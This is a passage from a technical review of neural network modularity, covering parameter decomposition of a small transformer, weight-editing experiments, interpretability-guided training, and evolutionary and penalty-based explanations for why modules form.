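Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, but not the two that convert tokens to activations and back. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces, and processing a token took an average of 205 of those, or about 2 per cent.

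The next table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model's predictions. The last column gives the percentage of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the catch-all matrix | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
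| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

Most of a language model's training goes into improvements as small as the drop in loss from 2.94 to 2.71. The needed pieces therefore account for much of the model's basic behaviour but leave out a good deal of what it learned later.

The results are worse under deliberate attack. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the difference between the two sets of predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero if they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the output was completely different. Some of this may be the harmless interference described above, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition would be much more robust.

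They also compared their pieces with transcoders, the main alternative. A transcoder is a wide substitute layer trained to reproduce the output of one of the model's own layers while activating only a few of its units on any input. Because a transcoder has its own weights, explaining it doesn't directly show how to edit the original model. Parameter decomposition lost less accuracy for a given number of active units when it was trained on the model's final output and the transcoders were trained on each layer's activations. This advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective, though parameter decomposition still depended less on which objective was used.

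In another test, a language model had to pick out the one text that didn't belong from a group that otherwise activated the same unit. It did about as well with the parameter pieces as with ordinary transcoders, as long as the researchers ignored very low importances. So we can't argue for parameter decomposition on the grounds that its units are easier to understand.

A better argument for the method is that the number of units it uses seems to depend on the network rather than on how many are available. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available units by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above). With transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available, because broad units split into narrower ones.

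However, a stable number of pieces doesn't mean that each run finds the same pieces. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) compares the pieces from two decompositions of this model that began from different random values. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, their average similarity was 0.51 for the directions they read from and 0.48 for the directions they write to. This is a serious reason to doubt that the method has found the network's own units rather than just one of several workable descriptions.

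### Computations that cross attention heads

The most interesting results concern attention. An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier token, and copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Each layer of this model has six heads. Their query weights form one matrix and their key weights form another, so a single piece can extend over several heads.

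In the second layer, one head gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, but Bushnaq and colleagues found a query piece and a key piece that together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had paid much attention to them, while ablating any other query piece made no visible difference. This is good evidence that the computation is spread across heads rather than contained in one. But these two pieces are necessary for over 96 per cent of tokens, so hardly any of the model's behaviour is independent of them. They may therefore be a good unit for understanding the network but not a module that could be removed safely.

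Other pieces are more selective. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and interacts with a key piece that responds to "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is", mostly in one head and less in another. The detector is crude and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits through the whole model. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a set of pieces that only had to be sufficient for this prediction, and ended with six, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895 when all the others were switched off. Four of the six carry the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other two respond to the verb. When the researchers instead chose the worst possible ablation of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six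 pieces support "her" but do not suppress the other pathways, which favour different words.

A search that accounted for such ablations kept 150 pieces, and 95 of these also appeared in the corresponding circuit for "The prince lost his". Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits are too small for the same reason, although an opponent that exploits interference may exaggerate the problem. Even the larger circuit does not explain the computation, because it shows how strongly one piece influences another on this sentence but not what function connects them.

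### Editing and extracting pieces

A rank-one piece is easy to edit because one can change what it writes without changing what it reads. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced its write direction with the direction for the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o", and its handling of colons in other contexts mostly stayed the same.

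Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the hand edit on the surrounding text but more across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures. They also acknowledge that they picked the example because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons. The experiment shows that people can predict an edit's effect from a piece's apparent role, but it gives little reason to prefer such edits when good training examples are available.

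Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a harder test on a transformer with 12 blocks. Their method decomposes only the parts of a network that matter for chosen inputs and leaves the rest in the catch-all matrix. The inputs were two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". Ablating the pieces specific to one line removed that line's completion and had almost no effect on other text. When they swapped the write directions of two pairs of pieces, the model completed each line with the other's abbreviation. Training had not optimised the pieces for swapping, so this result is better evidence that they correspond to real mechanisms than a successful reconstruction would be.

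The side effects were small because the method also used ordinary text during the decomposition. When Vigouroux and Sharkey used only the two lines of code, the parts still reproduced the right completions, but removing any of them disrupted unrelated text. So a part can produce the right outputs on the inputs a researcher cares about and still be useless as a module.

They also tried to isolate a larger ability, writing CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. In the four-layer model, they found 1,638 pieces that CSS needs, using about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition. A model with only these pieces behaved much like the original on CSS and broke down on English and on other programming languages. But they could not remove this ability alone by deleting all 1,638 pieces, because many of them also serve other text. So they looked for pieces that are rarely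 active outside CSS, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Ablating such pieces made the model worse at CSS without affecting the other languages. CSS as a whole therefore passes the "on" test for a module but fails the "off" test, while some small parts come close to passing both.

These are easy cases in small models. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect world knowledge to be harder to edit than a memorised abbreviation. They also point out that a network may perform a task with several redundant mechanisms. A decomposition that reproduces the output using one of them could miss the others, and a capability someone believed they had deleted would survive.

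Software engineers have instead divided trained classifiers by output class. A classifier with ten classes becomes ten modules, each of which keeps the parts of the network that matter for recognising one class. A developer can then reuse or replace one module without training a whole new classifier. However, the labels determine the module boundaries, so if cats and dogs both depend on the same edge detectors, the cat and dog modules each need a copy. Parameter decomposition would ideally find those detectors once, as pieces that both classes use. Dividing by class also requires a short list of classes. The language model above chooses among 50,277 tokens, and one module per token would explain very little.

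### Using the units to guide training

All of these methods describe a network after training. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using such descriptions during training. It comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company that employs half of the people who developed the adversarial method. Goodfire calls the approach intentional design: split each training update into parts with understandable labels, then choose which parts the model should learn.

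The essay's main example is a text that solves mathematics problems in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on it would make a model better at mathematics but also more likely to talk like a pirate. Goodfire splits the update using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as combinations of a few labelled directions. One could then keep the mathematics part of the update and discard the pirate part. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient does not work, because the model still learns the pirate voice in another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem, but the essay does not explain them.

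Goodfire has used interpretability differently in training, to reduce false statements. It trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's activations, and rewarded the model based on the probe's output. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, so the model could not gain reward by changing its activations to avoid detection. Goodfire reports that this method worked over billions of tokens of training. However, the probe detects a property of the model's answers and does not separate one mechanism from another.

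Parameter pieces should suit this purpose better than activations, because a training update is a change to the weights. In the 2 by 2 example, adding 0.1 to all four weights strengthens only the first piece, from 4v₁v₁ᵀ to 4.2v₁v₁ᵀ. Adding 0.1 to the top-left weight alone strengthens both pieces by 0.05 and creates two new connections, each reading along one direction and writing along the other. A researcher who knew what the pieces did could use this breakdown to predict what an update would teach the network. Bushnaq and colleagues list this use as future work, and Goodfire includes parameter decomposition among the tools that still need to be developed for intentional design.

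Interpretability has already guided some training, but these examples used activations, not parameter components. One obstacle to using parameter components is that training changes them. As the new connections in the example show, an update can create mechanisms that the existing components do not describe, and those components may also change their roles. Researchers would have to update the decomposition as training continued, and decomposing the four-layer model took 400,000 training steps.

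## Whether modules form without being asked for

A trained network would be easier to split into parts if training already tended to produce modules. Biologists have long studied why modularity arises without a designer, as it has in organs, brains and gene networks. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides the proposed explanations into two classes. Either modularity gives an organism a direct advantage, such as robustness or faster adaptation, or it is a side effect of some other process.

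Most of the evidence comes from simulated evolution, in which a computer copies the best networks in a population with random changes, tests the copies and repeats. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a single network in the direction that lowers its loss, so an explanation that holds for evolution may not apply to it.

### Goals that change but share sub-problems

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that modules evolve under "modularly varying goals", which keep changing but always consist of the same sub-problems. In one of their experiments, small networks received an eight-pixel image in which certain patterns on the left and right halves counted as objects. One goal was to report whether both halves contained an object, and the other was to report whether at least one did. Networks that evolved under one fixed goal did not form separate modules. When the goal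 alternated, the networks developed a module for each half and a small final part that combined the two answers.

Suppose the two modules output l and r, which are +1 if there is an object and −1 if there is none, and the last neuron outputs yes if l + r + b is at least zero. With a bias b of −1, it outputs yes only if both sides have an object, because 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 but 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With b = 0, one object is enough, because 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Changing this one bias from −1 to 0 therefore turns AND into OR. In an entangled network, there may be no neuron that outputs l or r, and the same switch may require changing many weights.

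Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. In an even simpler case, a 2 by 2 weight matrix has to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). Any matrix whose rows each add up to 1 does this, including one that mixes the two signals, with rows (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4). If the goal changes to turning (1, −1) into (1, −1), this matrix gives (−0.4, 0.2), so it has to change. Only the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which keeps the two signals separate, meets both goals and can stay the same when they alternate.

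Gradient descent would also find this matrix, and it would do so just as well without the alternation if the training data contained both examples from the start. So part of the effect also occurs in ordinary training, where varied data produces it.

The rest may not apply to networks trained by gradient descent. AND and OR require different answers to the same image, so no fixed network can do both tasks, and evolution favours the lineages that switch between them fastest. Gradient descent doesn't select networks for how fast they adapt. Developers also usually train on many tasks together and indicate in the input which task applies, so the weights don't have to change between tasks.

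Even in evolution, the effect depends on how mutations work. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals lead to modular structure if mutations multiply the strength of an interaction by a random number, but not if they add one. Multiplication barely changes a strength near zero, so weak connections tend to stay weak, whereas addition soon moves them away from zero. Gradient descent also changes weights by adding to them, which is a reason to expect fewer modules. The comparison is loose, though, because gradient steps aren't random. Also, if a signal passes through two weights in turn, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so gradient descent changes both slowly when both are near zero.

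Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) obtained modular networks on the same image task when the goals varied, but the effect was weaker when the goals changed slowly. A later informal attempt with a simpler rule for choosing parents produced entangled networks under both fixed and alternating goals.

Sandbrink (2024) had more success with gradient descent in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*. The tasks came in blocks, and gradient descent adjusted both the weights of a linear network and a set of gates that controlled which weights were in use. The weights formed modules for tasks or sub-tasks, and the gates learned to switch between them. However, the gates had to change faster than the weights, and their values had to stay between zero and an upper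 limit. The network therefore already had a mechanism for switching, and training only had to determine what each gate controlled.

Salatiello suggests that varying goals may also explain why training on many tasks has produced modularity in convolutional and recurrent networks. But tasks with separable parts are not enough. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, recurrent networks had to remember two independent signals, a task that two separate modules could have handled, but neurons came to respond to mixtures of the two. Separate groups formed only when the researchers also minimised the mutual information between them, a measure of how much one group's activity reveals about the other's.

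### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues tested an explanation of the other class, in which modularity is a side effect. Connections in a brain use space and energy, so evolution should favour networks with fewer and shorter ones, and these may happen to be modular. They used Kashtan and Alon's image task and kept its goal fixed at AND. One set of simulations selected networks only for accuracy. The other also selected for low connection cost, which is the sum of the squared lengths of all connections when the neurons are placed to minimise that sum. Accuracy mattered more, because the algorithm used connection cost in only a quarter of its comparisons.

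They ran each version 50 times, with 1,000 networks per generation for 25,000 generations, and examined the best network from each run. They then counted how many generations networks with perfect accuracy needed to adapt to a new goal.

| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
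| Separate neurons that solve each side perfectly | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

Three generations is plausible for a modular network. In these simulations, each neuron's bias has a 1 in 24 chance of moving one step up or down in each copy. Among 1,000 copies of the ideal network described above, about 20 would therefore switch from AND to OR straight away, although most would also have other mutations.

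The result did not depend on the geometry of the task. Clune and colleagues got similar results when they shuffled the positions of the inputs and when the cost was only the number of connections. However, selection had to favor sparse wiring. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not produce modular networks.

They also searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity, and found networks with perfect accuracy throughout the range. This explains why accuracy alone didn't produce modules. The same reasoning applies to gradient descent, because minimizing the loss doesn't favor modular networks over entangled ones with the same loss.

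In one of their control experiments, networks had to report whether any four pixels were on, a task that needs information from the whole image and does not split into a left half and a right half. The connection cost still raised Q, though less than on the divisible task. A connection cost can therefore produce wiring that looks modular by a structural score such as Q even when the task has no separate functions for the modules to perform.

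*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that connection costs also lead to hierarchy, with modules arranged in levels. Without the cost, networks did not become hierarchical even on hierarchical tasks.

The obvious equivalent of a connection cost in gradient descent is a penalty on the weights. Many training procedures already have one, but the usual penalty, on squared weights, can favour more connections. If two inputs always have the same value, a neuron can use one of them with a weight of 1 or both with weights of 0.5. The squared penalty is 1 for the single connection and 0.5 for the two. A penalty on absolute values is the same in both cases, while Clune and colleagues' cost would favour the single connection. Connection length also has no meaning in an ordinary artificial network, because its neurons have no positions.

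Results with trained networks are mixed. Clune and colleagues mention that Jacobs and Jordan (1992) made networks more modular by using a learning algorithm that favoured short connections, but that later work failed to reproduce this with other learning algorithms. Béna and Goodman discuss two later studies that gave neurons positions and penalised connections. Both obtained modular networks, but each needed an additional regularisation or optimisation technique.

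*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports more encouraging results for networks trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to navigate simple environments. As the connection penalty rose, separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement formed. In one of the three environments, some networks also lost all connections to one of their four actions, but separate horizontal and vertical modules still controlled the other three. Raising the penalty beyond a certain strength made the reward collapse. The modules formed without anyone specifying their functions, but only because someone had added the penalty and chosen a suitable strength.

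### Specialisation under limited resources

Another proposal is that modules form when a system takes on a second job that partly differs from the first. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* describes simulated gene networks that evolved for 2,000 generations to produce one pattern of gene activity and then for 8,000 generations to produce two. Modularity increased after the second pattern was added, and it increased more in sparse networks. But in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, where the target patterns alternated, modularity did not increase at any setting, even in a variant that involved only half of the genes.

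Béna and Goodman's two-module networks are a more direct test for machine learning because they were trained with gradient descent. The main result, described earlier, is that structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity. Béna and Goodman also varied the data and the network's size and wiring to find out when specialisation does occur.

Modules specialise only if their inputs are separable. When the two digits were strongly correlated, specialisation disappeared, because a module that recognised one digit also had a lot of information about the other. Specialisation was stronger when each module received letters from its own part of the alphabet, because learning one module's letters then helped less with recognising the other's.

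Limited resources also help modules specialise, but which limit matters most depends on the inputs each module receives. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules mattered most. When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and the modules divided the work only if each was too small to recognise both digits by itself.

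When each module had its own output and the network used the more confident output as its answer, one module unexpectedly often determined every answer while the other supplied it with information. Béna and Goodman point out that this is also a form of specialisation, although it scores low on their measures because the module that determines the answer needs information about both digits.

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version of the work, used modules of 100 neurons. Two of its three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5, when fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections between the modules remained. But 1 per cent of 10,000 is 100 connections in each direction, for a task that needs one bit. Q depends on the share of connections between modules, whereas the capacity to exchange information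 depends more on their number. With two groups of 2,000 neurons, 1 per cent would be 40,000 connections in each direction, so a high Q in a large network is even weaker evidence of separate functions.

It is hard to say what scarcity implies for language models. They have far more neurons than these toy networks, which should weaken the pressure to divide the work, but they also have to represent far more features.

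Competition during training may produce modules where separate wiring does not. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes training in which groups of neurons compete for inputs. It reports groups whose activity correlates with particular classes, while the network's accuracy stays close to usual. This is mainly evidence of usage-based modularity, and the designer adds the competition.

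### Does modularity help a network generalise?

If modular networks generalised better, that would be another reason to expect modules to form. The argument is that many situations are new combinations of familiar sub-problems. A modular network can reuse its solution to each sub-problem and change only how it combines them, while an entangled network has to relearn much more.

The adaptation times in Clune and colleagues' experiment fit this argument, and Mengistu and colleagues found that hierarchy improved adaptability even after they controlled for modularity. *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2024) compared recurrent networks with and without built-in modules on a memory task. The modular networks trained faster, generalised better and withstood some kinds of damage better. They still performed well when training changed only the connections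 between modules.

Clune and colleagues' modular networks also had fewer neurons and connections, so part of their advantage may come from having fewer values to optimise rather than from modularity. Their test measured how quickly a network learned a related goal, not how well it handled new examples of the same task. Both goals used exactly the sub-problems that the modules had already solved. Béna and Goodman cite research in which networks developed specialised parts but did not always recombine them for new problems.

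Even if modularity improves generalisation, gradient descent may not produce it. The loss is calculated on the training examples, so performance on unseen examples affects the weights only indirectly, when developers choose architectures and training methods that generalise well. Evolution has a similar problem, as Clune and colleagues explain. Adaptability is beneficial only in the long term, so selection for it may be too weak to explain the modularity found in nature.

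### Measurements on ordinary networks

Filan and colleagues made an early systematic attempt in 2021 to measure whether modules form on their own during training. They found that trained networks were typically more clusterable than randomly initialised ones, and often more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. So training creates some structure beyond what the sizes of the weights alone would produce. However, a network can be more clusterable than a random one and still be heavily entangled.

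Golechha and colleagues measured how entangled a network is after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided a layer into clusters with a modified version of Filan and colleagues' method. With two clusters, clusterability C was 0.6, where chance is 0.5. If the clusters are of equal size, the average squared weight inside them is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times the average between them, so a typical weight inside a cluster is only about 22 per cent larger than a typical weight between them. With more clusters, C was lower still. Results were similar for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

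The true maximum could be higher than this figure, because nobody can check every possible split of a large layer and the clustering method may have missed a better one. The figure may also overstate how modular the layer is. An arbitrary split has an expected value of 0.5, so a method that searches for a good split would find slightly more than 0.5 even in a matrix of random numbers. Neither error is likely to change the conclusion that this layer does not divide into two nearly separate groups of neurons.

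The network could still have functional modules. One reason is that C uses neurons as its units. In the earlier example of two neurons that store a sum and a difference, all four incoming weights have the same absolute value, so C is exactly 0.5, even though the two quantities lie along separate directions.

Small modules can also have almost no effect on C. Suppose a layer has 100 input neurons and 100 output neurons, and five of each form a completely isolated module. The other 95 inputs all connect to the other 95 outputs, and every connection has the same absolute weight. There are 5 × 5 + 95 × 95 = 9,050 connections. If we split the layer into two equal clusters and keep the module in one of them, 25 + 45 × 45 + 50 × 50 = 4,550 connections lie inside a cluster, so C is only about 0.503 despite the isolated module.

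Finally, C measures weights, not the signals that pass through them. A large weight between two clusters has no effect if the neuron it reads from is never active on real inputs. If that neuron always has the same nonzero value, the weight only adds a constant, as a bias would.

The ablation results also show that a network with a low score can still have specialised parts. Groups in Golechha and colleagues' ordinary image classifier specialised in particular labels. They found hardly any specialisation by subject in Gemma, a language model they trained on chemistry questions. In an ordinary GPT-2, at least three of the four clusters in a layer could often each predict the right token with the other three switched off. But the clusters in the ordinary language models were arbitrary groups of neurons, so there is no reason to expect them to match the models' functional parts, and the rest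 of the network was still running. These tests therefore leave open whether language models have functional modules with other boundaries.

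## Penalising connections between groups of neurons

Ordinary training leaves a layer only slightly more clusterable than chance. Adding a loss term that penalises connections between groups of neurons can increase this. One method assigns neurons to groups in advance and penalises the weights between groups. Another gives every neuron a position in space and penalises long connections, so that groups can form wherever they reduce the penalty. Both methods separate the wiring very well, but only some of the resulting groups have separate computational roles.

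### Rewarding clusterability

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, reward a network during training for a high clusterability C, the share of a layer's squared weight that lies within clusters. The loss becomes

L = L_CE − λ(C₁ + C₂ + …),

where L_CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of how wrong the predictions are, and there is one C for each weight matrix that they want to separate. The number λ sets how much accuracy training will give up for separation. The procedure has four steps:

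1. Train the network on cross-entropy alone for t steps. The choice of t made no difference to the results, so in most experiments t was zero.
2. Divide the neurons on both sides of each chosen matrix into k clusters.
3. Calculate C for each matrix and add it to the loss.
4. Train on the combined loss for the remaining steps.

For step 2, Golechha and colleagues first tried a clustering algorithm that groups neurons whose weights change together. This gave a slightly better starting point, but the advantage disappeared during training. They therefore cut each layer into equal consecutive blocks, so a layer of 64 neurons has four clusters of 16. This loses nothing in a new network, because the neurons are still interchangeable and training can build a function in any block. But the neurons of a trained language model already have roles, so arbitrary blocks will split existing computations,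 which further training has to rebuild.

The paper's text gives λ as 40 and its list of settings gives 20, but the results were reportedly stable across various values. Either value strongly favours a high C. With four clusters and λ = 40, raising C from the random level of 0.25 to 1 in a single matrix lowers the loss by 30, while a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has a cross-entropy of only about 2.3.

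The new term shrinks each weight between clusters in proportion to its size and enlarges each weight within a cluster. Because C is the share of the total squared weight that lies within clusters, it can also rise without any weight between clusters shrinking. Suppose the squared weights add up to 50 within clusters and 50 between them, so that C = 0.5. If a neuron that is never active then gains an outgoing weight of 30 within its own cluster, the first sum grows by 900 and C rises to 950/1000 = 0.95, but the network's output doesn't change. There is no evidence that training raises C this way, but the possibility is a reason to check a high C by deleting the weights between clusters and measuring the accuracy again.

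In language models, Golechha and colleagues applied the penalty term to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The next table shows the effect on Pythia-70m after two epochs of fine-tuning (two further passes through a dataset).

| Number of clusters | C expected by chance | C before fine-tuning | C after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
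| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

These values are impressive, but they allow considerable communication between clusters because C is calculated from squared weights. With eight clusters, about 5 per cent of the squared weight lies between clusters. If all activations have a similar size and vary independently, the signal a neuron receives from other clusters is about 24 per cent as large as the signal from its own cluster (the square root of 0.054/0.946).

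### Smaller circuits without more specialisation

The paper's conclusions differ between its earlier and later versions. According to the earlier one, the clusters specialise. In a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was nearly sufficient for recognising ships, and another was both sufficient and necessary for deer. The ship cluster also helped with aeroplanes and birds, and Golechha and colleagues suggested that it might respond to pointed fronts. The classifier was more than 95 per cent accurate on every class, but this was probably measured on the training images. It had only one convolutional layer with 16 channels and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which is hardly enough to reach 95 per cent on new photographs.

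The earlier version did not run the same test on a classifier trained without the penalty, but its successor, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, does. Clusters in the ordinary classifier specialise too, which is not very surprising because there are ten labels and only four clusters, and even arbitrary groups of neurons are unlikely to contribute equally to every label. The later version, which also tests Gemma, concludes that the penalty produces smaller circuits but no more specialisation than ordinary training, and its title no longer includes the claim that modular training aids interpretability.

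Golechha and colleagues measured the size of a circuit by repeatedly removing weights that did not help to recognise a given label and counting those left. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary classifier had 61 per cent more parameters on average than those in the classifier trained with the penalty. They found a similar effect for handwritten digits. Some of the difference probably follows directly from the penalty. With four clusters, three quarters of the weights in a matrix lie between clusters, and the penalty has already brought these close to zero, so the procedure can remove them whatever the network has learned.

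Golechha and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that modular networks are simpler. A layer can represent a number of nearly independent features that grows exponentially with its number of neurons. They argue that if we split the layer into separate clusters, we should add the clusters' feature counts instead of multiplying them, which gives a far smaller total. Adding is only right for features that lie entirely within one cluster. If each of four clusters can be in any of m states, the whole layer can still be in m⁴ states, not 4m. The saving is therefore real if researchers can study each cluster separately, which the experiments were meant to test.

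The results for GPT-2 small are harder to interpret. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, with four clusters, and applied the "on" test to each. The main text of the earlier version reports that the modular model needs only one or two clusters for most tokens, while the ordinary model often needs three or four. But according to an appendix, these numbers count the clusters that fail when left on alone. If so, three of the four clusters in the modular model could often each predict the token alone. The share of tokens that no single cluster could predict alone fell from about 30 per cent in the ordinary model to about 1 per cent in the modular one.

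This looks like redundancy rather than a division of labour. Alternatively, the clustered layers may have contributed less after fine-tuning, and the rest of the model made the predictions. Switching off all four clusters at once would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why separate wires can share a role

The clusterability loss contains no term for what the clusters compute. Suppose the correct output is a + b. In a network with two isolated clusters, one could compute a and the other b, or each could compute (a + b)/2. Both networks give the correct output and have C = 1, so their loss is the same. But in the second network, neither cluster has a role of its own, and switching off either one halves the output on every input.

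This duplication is possible only if each cluster receives all the information it needs, as it usually does. Even if a transformer's feed-forward layers are split into separate blocks, attention and the residual stream still connect all the blocks to one another. Béna and Goodman saw the same problem on a small scale when both modules received both digits. An alternative is to make modules compete for inputs, so that they learn from different examples.

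Separating the wiring may not change the algorithm a network learns. Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It solved the task completely, and every part of it became completely clusterable. Its representation of the numbers had nearly the same mix of frequencies as an ordinary network's, which suggests that it had learned the same method in a different layout. The computation is therefore no more modular than an ordinary network's, though the layout might still help researchers search for circuits.

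### Giving neurons a position

An older method does not need anyone to choose the groups. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, suspect that artificial networks are less modular than brains because permutation symmetry makes a neuron's position in its layer irrelevant, whereas long connections are costly in a brain. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, places the neurons in a plane, with each layer as a row, and uses the loss

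L = L_pred + λ(Σ d·|w| + Σ y·|b|), with d = |x − x′| + y.

Here L_pred is the ordinary loss, w is a weight, b is a bias, x and x′ are the horizontal positions of the two neurons that the weight connects, and y is the distance between layers. In the experiments with formulas, a layer was 2 units wide and y was 0.1. The penalty therefore multiplied the size of a weight by 0.1 if one neuron was directly above the other, and by 2.1 if the connection spanned the whole width. If the layers had no width, the penalty would be the standard penalty on absolute values, which makes a network sparse but doesn't favour local connections.

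Gradient descent alone often gets stuck because two neurons that work together may start at opposite ends of a layer, and moving their function closer through small weight changes would temporarily worsen the predictions. Liu and colleagues therefore also swap neurons, along with all their weights. This shortens connections and, because of permutation symmetry, leaves the output unchanged.

Trying every order of the neurons would be impossible, so the method ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights and considers only the top k. It tests swapping each of these with every other neuron in the layer and keeps the swap that reduces the penalty most. The reported computation for a round is O(nkL) for L layers of n neurons. With 1,000 neurons in a layer and k = 30, there are about 30,000 possible swaps per layer, and a round ran only every 200 training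 steps. The computation grows in proportion to the layer's width if k stays fixed, but with the square of the width if k has to grow in proportion to the width.

In an early experiment with this penalty, a network received four numbers and had to output x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. With the full method, it formed two parallel modules, presumably one for each product. With the ordinary sparsity penalty alone, the network was fairly sparse but not modular, and its loss was higher.

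Other formulas produced different network structures, each matching a structure already in the task. When one output depended only on x₂ and x₄ and another only on x₁ and x₃, the network split into two unconnected parts. When three outputs were different sums of the same squares, the last hidden layer had only three active neurons, one for each square. When the output was a distance, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), a single neuron in one layer carried the quantity under the root.

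Modular addition gave a less clear result, because the structural modules shared one function. A network that had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 split into three modules, which looked like separate trees in a drawing of the weights. All three represented the numbers in some way and contributed to every answer. Accuracy was 100 per cent with all three and fell to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on which one was removed. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. But if each module were usually right on its own, losing one would do little harm, so the modules probably combine partial evidence.

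The division also depended on chance. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only one millionth to the starting weights considerably changed the connections near the output, though the modules mostly stayed in the same places. In a task on the 24 ways of rearranging four objects, by contrast, exactly nine input neurons remained active, as one might expect because the rearrangements can be written as 3 by 3 matrices. One of the nine indicated whether a rearrangement was even or odd.

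In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues applied the method to recurrent networks of 400 neurons, arranged on a square grid, that learned 20 cognitive tasks. Ordinary sparse training already produced groups of neurons with similar activity, but the neurons in each group were scattered across the grid. With the distance penalty, neurons with similar activity also became neighbours and connected more strongly to each other. The paper calls the grouping by activity functional modularity, but it is closer to usage-based modularity.

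### A module for each direction of movement

The best evidence that a penalty on connections can produce separate functions comes from reinforcement learning. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* applies a version of the distance penalty to agents that move through small grids to reach a goal. The agent's network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the penalty on each weight is

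log((d − 0.95)·|w| + 1).

The distance d runs from 1 for a straight connection to about 1.41 for the longest. Subtracting 0.95 from d makes the penalty on the longest connection about nine times that on a straight one for small weights, instead of 1.41 times. The logarithm penalises two small weights more than a single weight of the same total size, which encourages the network to have few connections. After 4 million steps, the researchers deleted weights below 1 per cent of the largest in their layer and trained for another 2 million steps without the penalty. The deleted weights stayed at zero, which preserved the modules.

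Since nobody had assigned neurons to groups, the researchers also had to find the modules. A standard algorithm that searches for the division with the highest Q often split modules between layers, so the researchers merged neighbouring groups whenever this improved a combined score. The score measures how isolated the groups are and how well they match groups of neurons with correlated activations.

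The researchers tested what the modules did by changing their weights before running the agent. In one test they set all of a module's parameters to −50, which should disable it. In another they reversed the sign of every parameter, which should make the module output wrong instructions. The table shows the results for a strongly penalised agent that had to reach the correct one of two keys.

| Change to the network | Up or down moves | Left or right moves | Success rate |
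|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| Up–down module disabled | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| Left–right module disabled | 97% | 3% | 39% |
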